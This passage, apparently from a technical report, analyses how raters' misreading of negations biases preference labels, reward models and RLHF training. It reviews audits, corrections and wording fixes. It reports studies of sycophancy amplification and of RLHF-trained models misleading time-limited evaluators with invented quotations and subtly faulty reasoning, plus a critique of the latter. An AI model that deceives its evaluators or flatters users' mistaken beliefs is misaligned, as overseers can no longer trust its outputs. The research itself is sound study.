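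Auditors can also mistake raters' stylistic preferences for comprehension errors. In two datasets labelled by people, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the odds of choosing a response were 1.37 and 1.24 times as high if it contained "rather than", after allowing for length, though such responses may be better in other ways. If raters in an audit favour a contrastive phrasing equally whether its claim is true or false, and answer the follow-up question correctly, they probably understood the claim and like the phrasing.

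A few mistakes in the answer key can look like an effect of negation. Suppose raters misjudge only 4% of negated claims, but the key is wrong for 2 of the 40 negated items. The measured error rate is then

$$0.05 \times 0.96 + 0.95 \times 0.04 = 8.6\%$$

or more than double the true rate. The usual sign is that one or two items account for most of the errors and that careful people with unlimited time "fail" them too. Depth-charge sentences produce the same pattern because nearly everyone misreads them. So the auditor should go back to the logic of a suspicious item and not simply change the key to match the majority.

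Finally, high agreement between raters does not mean that they are right. If 90% of raters misread a sentence in the same way and the other 10% read it correctly, two raters chosen at random will agree 82% of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions such as sustained stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, and that quality checks based on agreement would not remove the resulting bias. They propose this as a hypothesis to test and have no data on it yet.

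Agreement can look high simply because one answer is common. Zamaraeva and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 73.6% of items, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.18 because both considered most uses legitimate and would have agreed on about 68% of items by chance. An audit with an answer key should report both accuracy and agreement for each combination of polarity and truth. High agreement and low accuracy on the same items point to a shared misreading or a faulty key.

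## From rater errors to biased labels and rewards

If raters misjudge 12% of the negated claims that decide a comparison, the reward model will still score the better response higher, but its lead will be more than a third smaller than for a matching affirmative claim. If they misjudge 72%, as they may with depth-charge sentences, the worse response will score higher. Extra raters and standard corrections for noisy labels only partly fix this and sometimes make it worse.

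These calculations assume that flip rates equal laboratory error rates. This is their weakest assumption, because no study has measured flip rates on negated claims in preference data.

### The score gap for one decisive claim

Suppose two responses differ in a single claim, so that anyone who understands it picks the right response, and a share $e$ of raters misread it. If the reward model scores the better response $d$ points higher, its average penalty under the Bradley-Terry formula is

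$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(d) - e\log\sigma(-d)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(d) = 1-e$, that is, when the model predicts the right label exactly as often as raters give it. Solving for the gap gives

$$d = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

The table applies this to single labels and to the majority vote of three independent raters. If each rater is right with probability $a$, the majority is right with probability $a^3 + 3a^2(1-a)$.

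| Deciding claim | Flip rate | Fitted gap | One rater correct | Majority of three correct | Fitted gap with majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.04 | 3.18 | 0.96 | 0.995 | 5.36 |
| One "not" | 0.12 | 1.99 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3.18 |
| Depth-charge sentence | 0.72 | −0.94 | 0.28 | 0.19 | −1.44 |

The first two flip rates come from Wang and colleagues' Experiment 1b. The third comes from Amouyal and colleagues, who counted late answers as wrong, so this rate is probably too high.

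A smaller lead for the right response matters when the wrong response has another quality that raters like. Suppose the wrong response has a warmer tone, which gives it a 2.5-point advantage, and that scores for tone and correctness add up. The right response then leads by 0.68 points on an affirmative claim but trails by 0.51 on a negated one, even though 88% of raters read the negated claim correctly.

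The formula also assumes that the reward model can fit each kind of pair separately. A real reward model shares what it learns across pairs, so what it learns from plain claims might partly correct the errors on negated ones, or those errors might spread to other sentences.

If 20% of raters skim, never reach the claim, and choose at random, the reward gaps fall to 1.88 for affirmative claims and 1.41 for negated ones. The difference between the two gaps shrinks from 1.19 to 0.47.

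### What majority votes can and cannot fix

A majority vote of three raters cuts the error rate on negated claims from 12% to 4%, which gives these pairs the same fitted gap as affirmative pairs with one rater. But using three raters for every pair also raises the affirmative gap, to 5.36. This makes the labels more accurate overall but widens the difference between the two gaps from 1.19 to 2.18. Under these assumptions, using the extra raters only on pairs whose label depends on a negation would be cheaper and would treat the two kinds of claim more equally.

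The 4% figure holds only if all negated claims are equally hard. If raters misjudge half of them 4% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, the average is still 12%, but the majority is wrong on 5.4% of the claims. If all raters misread the same 12% of claims, the majority is also wrong on 12%.

Voting also can't remove an error that working conditions cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write the probability of a given preference as

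$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under normal conditions, $f$ is the share of labels that raters gave under altered conditions, and $\delta$ is how far those conditions shift the probability. The shift $f\delta$ stays the same however many labels the developer averages, even if the raters are independent. They have emotional strain in mind, but the arithmetic applies equally to haste. Suppose raters produce half the labels in a hurry, and hurrying raises errors on negated claims from 12% to 22%. The flip rate settles at 17%, and the fitted gap at 1.59.

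Correlation between raters doesn't change this average, but it makes the estimate less precise, as it does in an audit. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

### Bias between two correct responses

Misreading can also favour one of two equally good responses. Suppose both make a true claim, one in affirmative and one in negated form, and a rater judges each claim separately. The rater accepts the affirmative claim 96% of the time and the negated one 88% of the time. The possible outcomes are:

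- only the affirmative claim seems true: $0.96 \times 0.12 = 11.5\%$
- only the negated claim seems true: $0.04 \times 0.88 = 3.5\%$
- both seem true or both seem false: 85.0%

If ties split evenly, the affirmative response wins $11.5 + 42.5 = 54\%$ of comparisons, for a fitted gap of 0.16. In general, its advantage over 50% is half the difference between the two acceptance rates. The 88% figure assumes that raters err equally often on true and false negated claims, as Experiment 1b found. If raters reject true negated claims more often than they accept false ones, as in two other experiments, the advantage is larger. It is smaller if raters notice an apparent falsehood but don't care much about it.

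Majority voting makes this bias worse. A vote of three raises the affirmative response's share from 54% to 56%, and a vote of five raises it to 57%.

The treatment of ties matters more. If raters can answer "about equal" and the developer discards those answers, the affirmative response wins 77% of the remaining comparisons and the fitted gap is 1.19. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side brings the gap back to 0.16. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping "about equal" as a separate answer, which corresponds to a range of small score gaps that the reward model learns from the data. Fitted to these pairs alone, this model would give a gap of 0.64. This is larger than the gap from splitting ties evenly because most of the few raters who see a difference favour the affirmative response.

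### How many labels would change

The effect on a whole dataset depends on the share of pairs in which a negated claim determines which response is better. Nobody has published that share for preference data, though the removal test described earlier would measure it. The scenarios below assume a 4% error rate on matching affirmative claims.

| Scenario | Pairs that turn on a negated claim | Error rate on those claims | Extra reversed labels per 100,000 pairs |
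|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 7% | 30 |
| Middle | 3% | 12% | 240 |
| High | 20% | 22% | 3,600 |

The 7% error rate is the low end of the laboratory range for negation, and the 22% rate is the earlier estimate for hurried raters. If each pair instead contains a true affirmative claim and a true negated one, half as many labels shift (15, 120 and 1,800).

In the low and middle scenarios, negation adds little noise to the whole dataset. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that a 10% increase in flipped labels can lower a trained model's win rate by 30%, but the middle scenario adds only 0.24%. A developer who cares only about average quality could reasonably spend the money elsewhere.

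However, these averages don't show where the errors occur. In the middle scenario, all 240 extra reversals are among 3,000 pairs, which may include most of the warnings and exceptions in the dataset. A model could have a good overall win rate without having learned enough about when to say that a drug is not safe.

### How training the model can amplify a small bias

After fitting the reward model, the developer trains the language model to earn high scores without drifting too far from its starting version. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ limits the drift. In the ideal solution, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use to trace the effect of rater bias, a shift of $\Delta r$ in the score gap multiplies the odds of one response over another by

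$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

Suppose that the language model initially writes the affirmative and negated versions equally often. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the reward gap of 0.16 between these two correct responses raises the odds of the affirmative version about fivefold. The model then writes the affirmative version 83% of the time, although raters chose it only 54% of the time.

Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a penalty of only 0.001, for which the formula predicts an implausibly large change, but they stopped after 20 training steps. The formula is more useful for predicting the direction of a bias's effect on the model than its size.

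In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average of $e^{r/\lambda}$ than responses that do not, where $r$ is a response's score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. If the penalty is strong, the model moves only a little, and the condition reduces to comparing average scores. If the penalty is weak, a few responses with exceptionally high scores can determine whether the behaviour becomes more common.

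The size of the change also depends on how varied the model's initial responses were. In the example above, a model that initially wrote the affirmative version 50% of the time ends up writing it 83% of the time, while one that started at 1% ends up at about 5%.

To trace the scores back to raters, Shapira and colleagues compare pairs in which only one response shows the behaviour. With affirmative and negated wording in place of agreement and correction, their measure of bias is the average over such pairs of

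$$\ln\frac{P(\text{affirmative preferred})}{P(\text{negated preferred})}$$

This average can be negative even if raters favour the affirmative response on most pairs. Suppose they slightly favour it (54%) on 80% of pairs, but strongly favour the negated response (80%) on the rest, perhaps because it contains a useful warning. The average is then −0.15, and light training would make negated wording more common. Good reasons for preferring negation in some pairs may therefore mask a bias against it in pairs that raters misread.

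Shapira and colleagues also tested the theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

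This is good evidence that a reward model's leaning predicts how optimisation changes behaviour. It does not show that raters caused the leaning, because the researchers did not examine the labels behind the reward models. They also did not test negation. A developer could do so in an afternoon by repeating the scoring step with matched affirmative and negated responses, without new human labels.

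### The evidence from time-limited evaluators

A more worrying possibility is that training teaches models to make whatever errors raters fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported an experiment that seemed to show this. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on preference labels. They trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, which would take most people far longer than three minutes to read.

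After training, evaluators approved more outputs, but the outputs were hardly more correct. The share of wrong answers about the stories that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the experiment and from 47% to 70% in another. For wrong programs, the share rose by 18 percentage points. Evaluators also became more confident when they made these mistakes. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented quotations and subtly faulty reasoning.

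The experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model did not see the story. A model that can't find the right answer, and can't be rewarded for giving it, has little to learn except how to sound convincing. When they used a newer model and supplied the full stories, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the score no longer rose while accuracy fell.

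However, they repeated only one of the three settings and did not rerun the human study. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes Wen and colleagues' reply. Wen and colleagues argue that cutting long texts is common in practice, and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

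That last point is relevant to misread negations, because a rater who overlooks a "not" also rewards an answer without seeing the information that makes it wrong. But the original experiment is now better evidence about training with missing information than about ordinary preference training. Chandna and colleagues still accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Whether a model would learn to exploit misread negations in particular is an open question.

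### Correcting for an average flip rate

If a developer knows how often raters flip labels, it can adjust the training loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Write $L(A \succ B)$ for the ordinary loss on the label "A is better". Their robust version is

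$$\hat{L}(A \succ B) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(A \succ B) - \varepsilon\,L(B \succ A)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, which must be below one half. The subtraction cancels the average effect of the flipped labels. If A is truly better, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of labels contribute $\hat{L}(A \succ B)$ and a share $\varepsilon$ contribute $\hat{L}(B \succ A)$. The terms in $L(B \succ A)$ cancel, leaving exactly $L(A \succ B)$. The same adjustment works for reward models.

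The correction requires more labels. Chowdhury and colleagues prove a bound on the error that grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, so at a flip rate of 12% a developer needs about 1.7 times as many labels for the same guarantee.

It also assumes one flip rate for all pairs. Suppose 20% of pairs turn on a negated claim and the rest on an affirmative one. The average flip rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.04 + 0.2 \times 0.12 = 0.056$$

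The robust loss in effect replaces the observed share $q$ of labels that favor a response with $(q-\varepsilon)/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The true share in this example is 1, because every rater who understands the claim picks the right response.

| Deciding claim | Labels for the right response | After correction with the average rate | After correction with the claim's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 0.96 | 1.02 | 1 |
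| Negated | 0.88 | 0.93 | 1 |

The average rate corrects the negated pairs too little and the affirmative pairs too much. A share of 1.02 is impossible, and it makes the loss keep falling as the score gap grows, so training increases the gap until something else stops it. The difference between the two kinds of pair also widens slightly, from 8 percentage points to 9.

The correction goes in the wrong direction for claims that most raters misread. If the same dataset includes a few depth-charge sentences, the correction lowers their share of right labels from 0.28 to 0.25. It also raises the 54% preference between two correct responses to 54.5%.

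An older method, conservative DPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This keeps the model from becoming overconfident but does not undo the flips. With the same average rate, it lowers the share for negated pairs from 0.88 to 0.84.

### Flip rates that depend on the pair

Xu and colleagues give each pair its own flip rate $\varepsilon_x$. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates the rate from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the model finds their text, and the current difference in score. The loss for a label is

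$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x(1-p)\right]$$

where $p$ is the model's probability that the label is what the rater really intended. A pair with an estimated flip rate of 50% has no influence on training. Above 50%, the method can treat the label as reversed, which makes it suitable in principle for depth-charge sentences.

Xu and colleagues tested it by reversing labels in two datasets and measuring how often the trained model ranked untouched pairs correctly. The table gives their results for a small model on one of the datasets, HH Golden.

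| Labels reversed | Ordinary DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 98.8% |

Robust DPO helped when 20% of labels were wrong, but at 40% it did worse than no correction. The second dataset showed the same pattern. These results support the calculation above, since robust DPO assumes that label flips don't depend on the content of the pair, and here they did.

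FA-DPO's near-perfect scores are weak evidence that it can handle real misreadings, which are much less regular than the flips it was tested on. The researchers used a formula to generate the flips, reversing a label whenever the formula gave a probability above 80%. The flips closely followed response length, which was available to FA-DPO. If raters flip 12% of the labels on negated claims, no feature of the text will identify which ones were flipped. The results without added flips are a better guide to natural errors. In those tests, FA-DPO ranked 73% of pairs in the second dataset correctly, compared with 68% for ordinary DPO, but its responses won no more often.

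None of FA-DPO's features indicates whether a pair depends on a negation. A developer could add one, but the labels alone may not be enough to estimate its effect. When 88% of labels favour a response, perhaps everyone prefers it and 12% misread it, or perhaps 12% really prefer the other one. Both explanations fit the data equally well. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimates of the flip rates converge quickly, but only if the model already has the true preferences. An audit with an answer key measures the flip rate directly, so the developer can fix $\varepsilon_x$ instead of learning it.

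Even a known flip rate can't correct the bias between two correct responses. If raters have no real preference, flipping any share of labels at random leaves the result at 50%, so no value of $\varepsilon_x$ can account for 54%. The correction has to specify which response the errors favor. One option is to use separate flip rates for pairs in which the negated response is better and pairs in which it is worse. FA-DPO can't currently do this because its features don't distinguish between the two responses.

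Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of the favoured kind of response. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest such penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic, and they warn that training may exploit mistakes in whatever detector triggers the penalty. A penalty on affirmative wording would cancel the 0.16-point advantage of affirmative claims, but it could also teach the model to add negations for their own sake.

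*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes a test that simulates another pattern of error, in which labels are more likely to be flipped when the two responses are similar in quality. This is a sensible way to model hesitation, but it models misreading poorly. Raters confuse the two ibuprofen responses because their wording is so similar, even though they are far apart in quality.

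### What published noise estimates count

Pan and colleagues estimated the share of noisy labels in five public datasets.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

None of these is a reliable flip rate for a robust loss, because nobody checked the labels against correct answers. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that disagree with a model's confident predictions. A flagged label may be a mistake, an unusual but sincere preference, or a correct label that the model got wrong.

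The highest estimates probably include a lot of legitimate disagreement. The PreferRead pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference data, and PreferRead's participants agreed on about 62% of them. If raters independently gave the wrong label 39% of the time, two of them would agree on only 52% of pairs. Pan and colleagues also train their reward models on single responses instead of pairs. If they ran Cleanlab the same way, it would have had trouble distinguishing a response that narrowly won its comparison from one that narrowly lost, even if every label was right.

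Shared misreadings cause the opposite problem. Suppose 72% of raters misread a construction and the model learns to agree with them. Cleanlab would then tend to flag the 28% of labels that are correct, so it would estimate the noise at 28% instead of 72%. A developer who deleted the flagged labels would keep only wrong ones.

Pan and colleagues' training method, SelectiveRM, might have a similar weakness. It leaves out samples whose labels conflict with those of texts that have similar internal representations in a language model, which it uses as a measure of similar meaning. "Ibuprofen is safe" and "ibuprofen is not safe" share almost all their words. If their representations are close together, SelectiveRM could discard a correct label on the second claim because it conflicts with labels on the first. This is an extrapolation, since Pan and colleagues tested the method with randomly flipped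 labels and did not look at negation. A developer could check by comparing how often the method discards correct labels on matched affirmative and negated items.

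## Changing the wording and the task to prevent errors

Labels are hard to correct afterwards without a good estimate of the flip rate, so a developer may prefer to prevent misreadings. Rewriting text in plain language has the best evidence. In trials with jury instructions and ballots, it raised the share of correct answers by 3 to 38 percentage points. But those trials changed many features of the text at once, and none involved preference labels. Highlighting has had mixed results, and comprehension questions and "cannot tell" buttons are supported mostly by reasoning rather than evidence.

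### Rewriting negated claims affirmatively

Raters can't forget to reverse the meaning if they judge "The door is open" instead of "The door is not closed". This conversion is safe because "not closed" leaves only one possibility, whereas replacing "not red" with any single colour would claim more than the original. "Not bad" doesn't convert to "good" because the two words are ends of a scale, and a mediocre film falls between them. Boise State University's *Design Surveys Using Evidence-Based Principles* similarly distinguishes "terrible" from "not excellent" as ways to reverse "excellent".

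A rewriter can test a conversion by looking for a situation in which one version is true and the other false.

| Original | Candidate rewrite | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| The door is not closed | The door is open | Yes |
| The coat is not red | The coat is blue | No, it could be green |
| The film is not bad | The film is good | No, it could be mediocre |
| Fewer than half of the patients had side effects | More than half of the patients had no side effects | Yes, but "no" brings its own errors |

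"Not safe" is also hard to reword affirmatively. "Unsafe" keeps a negative prefix, and "dangerous" sounds stronger. "Ibuprofen can harm the baby at 32 weeks" is affirmative, but it adds a reason that the response may not have given.

Most research on rewriting negated sentences as affirmative ones aims to help language models. *Leveraging Affirmative Interpretations from Negation Improves Natural Language Understanding* (2022) presents 153,000 automatically collected pairs of negated sentences and affirmative versions, such as "The lot has not been vacant" and "The lot has been occupied". Training on these pairs improved models' performance on language inference and sentiment analysis. *Paraphrasing in Affirmative Terms Improves Negation Understanding* (2024) reports that automatic paraphrases sometimes keep a negation or change the meaning. For example, replacing "I didn't go shopping today"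 with "I stayed home today" adds a claim, since the speaker may have gone to the park. These findings don't show whether human readers make fewer errors with affirmative versions.

A bad rewrite misleads every rater who sees it. Suppose rewriting lowers the error rate from 12% to 4%, but a share $w$ of the rewrites reverse the meaning. Rewriting then helps a single rater only if

$$0.04\,(1-w) + 0.96\,w < 0.12$$

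or $w$ below about 8.7%. With a majority vote of three raters, the limit drops to about 3.5%, because voting removes many of the raters' own errors but none of the rewriter's. A second person should therefore check each rewrite against the original.

### Trials of plain language

In a study published in 1979, Robert and Veda Charrow had 35 prospective jurors explain 14 standard jury instructions in their own words. The Charrows then removed the constructions that seemed to cause confusion, including multiple negatives and passives, and tested the new versions on 48 other people. Steele and Thornburg's *Jury Instructions* (1988) reports that comprehension improved by 35%. This is presumably a relative gain, since one instruction improved by 93%.

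Steele and Thornburg also describe experiments by Elwork, Alfini and Sales, and they ran their own with prospective jurors in Dallas. In *How Just Is Justice?* (2019), Randall tested Massachusetts jury instructions on 389 online workers, some of whom could read the text while they listened. In *Plain Language Makes a Difference When People Vote* (2010), Redish, Chisnell and colleagues had 45 people each vote on a traditional ballot and a plain-language one, following directions about whom to choose.

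| Trial | Correct with original wording | Correct with new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Elwork and colleagues, murder instructions | 51% | 66%, then 80% after a second rewrite |
| Elwork and colleagues, burglary instructions | 65% | 80% |
| Elwork and colleagues, jurors questioned after deliberating | 40% | 78% |
| Steele and Thornburg, five instructions | 13% | 25% |
| Randall, listening only | 67% | 79% |
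| Randall, listening and reading | 80% | 85% |
| Redish and colleagues, ballots | 86% | 90% |

Scores in Dallas were low partly because the test was strict. People heard each instruction once and had to restate its legally important points, and any point they left out did not count as correct.

Randall's participants who could read the text are the most similar to raters. Their five-point gain fell just short of statistical significance, as did the gain on the ballots. Having the text raised scores on the original instructions by 13 points, but raters already have the text.

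None of these trials isolates the effect of negation. Randall's rewrite of one instruction cut the negatives from six to three, but also removed all 11 passive verbs and explained the legal terms. The opinion polls on Holocaust denial are better evidence about negation, because the pollsters changed little beyond the confusing question.

Official rewrites can also alter the meaning. California's old jury instructions included the sentence "Innocent misrecollection is not uncommon." In the new version, people "often forget things or make mistakes in what they remember". This is much easier to follow, but "often" is stronger than "not uncommon", and "innocent" is missing. Those changes may be acceptable in a courtroom, but a rater judging whether a response is accurate needs to see the claim at its original strength.

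Simple sentences may not be enough for raters to understand a claim. The Center for Civic Design's *Explaining ballot questions in plain language* describes interviews with 36 people in California about a ballot question on sports betting. A draft with short, active sentences and no legal jargon puzzled some of them because they lacked context. Raters may likewise need to see the user's question and the surrounding passage alongside a rewritten claim.

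An audit should still include negated claims. Weijters and Baumgartner note that reversed survey items help control for people's tendency to agree with everything. If every test claim were affirmative and true, a rater who accepted everything would get a perfect score.

### Whether raters should see the text that users see

There is a good argument for showing raters the original response rather than a reworded one, because users will read the original. If most people misread a sentence, the sentence is faulty, and a reward model trained on labels for a reworded version won't learn to penalize it.

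An ordinary preference label doesn't record why a rater rejected a response. A rater who marks down "not unsafe" may dislike the phrase or may have misread it as "unsafe". Developers can separate the two by asking raters to judge whether the original text is clear, and separately whether the claim is true, using a checked rewrite and the relevant facts. Different people should make these judgements, because crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study let a bad overall impression affect their marks for factual accuracy.

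The developer can then decide how much each quality should count. If $T$ is 1 for a true response and 0 for a false one, and $C$ is clarity from 0 to 1, a simple rule for the score gap is

$$w_T\,(T_A - T_B) + w_C\,(C_A - C_B)$$

Suppose truth has weight $w_T = 3$ and clarity has weight $w_C = 1$. A true but convoluted response with a clarity of 0.3 scores 2.4 points higher than a false one with a clarity of 0.9. If both are true, the clearer one scores 0.6 points higher.

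Asking raters how clear a text seems would miss depth-charge sentences, which people confidently misread. A better measure is the share of readers who correctly answer a question about what the text states. If most readers interpret a response as dangerous advice, the developer should reject it even if it is literally true.

Separate judgements cost more, and how to weight them is a matter of opinion. They are probably worth collecting only for pairs where a hard-to-read claim decides the label.

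### Splitting responses into single claims

Splitting a response into short claims can expose an error that is easy to miss in a longer sentence. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a scientific claim with three parts, two of them true. An automatic checker accepted the whole claim but rejected the false part when it judged each part separately. Splitting might also help a human rater who is satisfied by the first two parts of a sentence.

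Splitting a response into separate claims can remove the conditions attached to them. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) examined a sentence from a medical answer advising that if tests are rare or uncommon, "they may recommend that you see a specialist". An earlier splitting method produced three claims from it: that the tests are rare, that they are uncommon, and that a specialist may be recommended. The first two present the condition as fact, and the third omits it. In three responses that the researchers checked by hand, 17 of the 75 claims from this method had lost a condition or qualifier. With instructions designed to preserve conditions, 4 of 39 claims had.

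Negation can lose its scope in the same way. "Do not take ibuprofen and warfarin together" forbids the combination:

$$\neg(\text{Ibuprofen} \wedge \text{Warfarin})$$

A careless split produces "Do not take ibuprofen" and "Do not take warfarin", which forbids both drugs:

$$\neg\,\text{Ibuprofen} \wedge \neg\,\text{Warfarin}$$

A rater could reject the second claim as dangerous advice to a patient who needs warfarin, although the response never gave it.

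*TriQua* (2026) includes a prompt that instructs the model doing the splitting to keep "not" with the relation it negates, instead of extracting a positive claim and adding the negation as a qualifier. Human checks are also useful, but they can miss small changes. In *FactEHR* (2024), the guidelines for expert reviewers include an example in which "No evidence of pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) becomes "No pneumothorax". The only error noted in the example is the omission of a different finding, although "no evidence of" is a weaker claim than "no".

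Splitting also takes a lot of rater time. Huang and colleagues' method produced about 14 claims per response, so a pair would require about 27 judgements. At ten seconds each, that takes four and a half minutes before the rater starts comparing the responses. The evidence that splitting helps comes from automatic checkers, and is inconsistent even there. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports no consistent gain in accuracy from splitting, at two to four times the cost. For raters, it makes more sense to extract only the claim that decides the comparison, together with its conditions.

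### Asking what a response states

Before choosing, raters can answer a question such as "According to Response A, does the policy cover floods?" Those who answer incorrectly have to reread the sentence. This question is meant to change how people read, whereas the audit question comes after the choice to avoid influencing it. The answer key covers only what the response states, not whether it is true, so one careful reader can prepare it without researching the subject.

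The question also points to the claim that matters, which may lead raters to give that claim too much weight. If questions appear only with negated claims, raters will learn to look for a "not", so some pairs without negated claims should have questions too. If the only options are "yes" and "no", a rater who guesses will be right half the time.

Restating the claim is a more demanding test than multiple choice, because the rater can't simply pick an option. It is also slower, and someone has to mark the answers. Jurors' comprehension scores vary partly because some researchers use paraphrasing and others use multiple choice, according to Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*. A rater who understood the claim may still restate it poorly by leaving something out.

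Raters can also copy the sentence without understanding it, so the task should require them to restate it without "not". They could use the method from *A Question-Answer Driven Approach to Reveal Affirmative Interpretations from Verbal Negations* (2022), in which annotators ask and answer questions about the affirmative counterpart of a negated verb. For "The clinic did not open until noon", a rater could ask "When did the clinic open?" and answer "At noon". If there is no affirmative answer, as with "The coat is not red", the task should let the rater keep the negation.

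### Highlighting negations and quantifiers

Bold type can help people notice an instruction. *The impact of text formatting on survey attention* (Moore, 2025) describes an experiment by the polling firm YouGov in which a survey question included an instruction to leave the answer blank or enter a particular word. When the instruction was in plain text, 71% of respondents followed it, compared with 84% when it was bold, 80% when it was underlined and 75% when it was in italics. But these respondents only had to notice the instruction, whereas a rater must also work out how a negation changes the claim.

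Examiners often print "NOT" in capitals, and good students still miss it. Chiavaroli (2017), in *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, describes a medical exam in which the best student got 99 of 100 questions right and missed only one about which statement was "NOT CORRECT". 77% of the class answered that question correctly. In another exam, candidates had to choose the eye condition "LEAST likely" to benefit from tinted lenses. Those who answered correctly did worse on the exam overall than those who did not, and the most popular wrong answer was a condition that tinted lenses do help. Chiavaroli suspects that strong candidates saw the familiar connection and overlooked "LEAST". There was no version without capitals for comparison, so the capitals may have prevented some errors, but they clearly did not prevent them all.

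Highlighting can also encourage people to skip the rest of the text. In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers classify research abstracts and product reviews. Good highlighting cut the median decision time by as much as 44% but did not significantly improve accuracy, and poor highlighting sometimes reduced it. The highlights marked passages relevant to a topic, not negations, so the results may not apply to preference labels.

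Highlighting every negation would put highlights in nearly every long response, and raters might stop noticing them. Highlighting only the decisive ones requires someone to find them first, and raters may then overlook a "prevent" or "unless" that the search missed. Highlighting is easy enough to try, but a developer should test it on matched items, including some with a missing highlight.

### More time, screening and training

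Longer time targets should mainly help raters who skim, since laboratory participants made some of these errors without time pressure. At $15 an hour, an extra minute costs 25 cents per label, or $25,000 for 100,000 labels. Giving the extra minute only to pairs where a negation decides which response is better would cost far less. But raters may not use the time to reread, especially if they earn more by finishing early. Reducing the number of pairs per shift would cost about the same, and none of these studies shows how much it would reduce misreading.

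Screening can remove the least accurate raters, but a short test is unreliable. Suppose a test has 20 negated claims and rejects anyone who misjudges four or more. It would reject 21% of raters whose true error rate is 12%, and pass 41% of those whose rate is 20%. A longer test would separate the two groups better. Screening may also exclude more people with less education, who made more voting errors in Redish and colleagues' study. Excluding them from labelling could hide the difficulties that similar users will have.

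Some indirect evidence supports training raters. On the traditional ballot, people got an average of 14.4 of 18 votes right if they used it first, and 16.3 if they had already used the plain ballot. Practice with a clear version may help people understand a harder one later. A developer could show raters pairs of equivalent claims, let them judge each one, and explain every mistake immediately. But even after practising with feedback, participants still rejected more than a fifth of true sentences such as "No trout are mammals". The developer should also test raters on new items some weeks later, because they may just memorise the practice sentences.

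### A "cannot tell" option

Raters who don't understand a response, or don't know the facts, often have to guess. A "cannot tell" button lets them say so. In the earlier example, 20% of raters skip the decisive claim and 12% of the others misread it, so about 20% of all labels are wrong. If everyone who skipped the claim used the button, wrong labels would fall to about 10% of the original total, but 20% of the labels would be missing. The error rate among the remaining labels would still be 12%, because people who confidently misread a claim have no reason to press the button.

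The option for raters who can't choose between two responses should distinguish "I can't follow the text" from "I don't know whether this is true", since the first calls for clearer wording and the second for a source. Raters should earn the same for either answer as for making a choice, or they will guess. Some may then use the option to avoid work, so the developer should compare how often different raters use it on the same pairs. Discarding the unanswered pairs could remove many of the dataset's warnings and exceptions, so it is better to send those pairs to a more careful rater.

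### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a developer has $2,000 to spend on preventing errors in 100,000 pairs, 3,000 of which depend on a negated claim. Labour costs 25 cents a minute. The error rates of 12% for negated claims and 4% for affirmative ones come from Wang and colleagues' picture task, and the other figures are assumptions.

The first expense is finding the right pairs. An automatic search selects 10,000 pairs whose responses differ in a negated claim. A trained reader sees the prompt and the differing sentences and decides whether removing the negation would change which response is better. At 20 seconds per pair, the reading costs $833. Suppose the reader finds 2,400 of the 3,000 pairs where it would.

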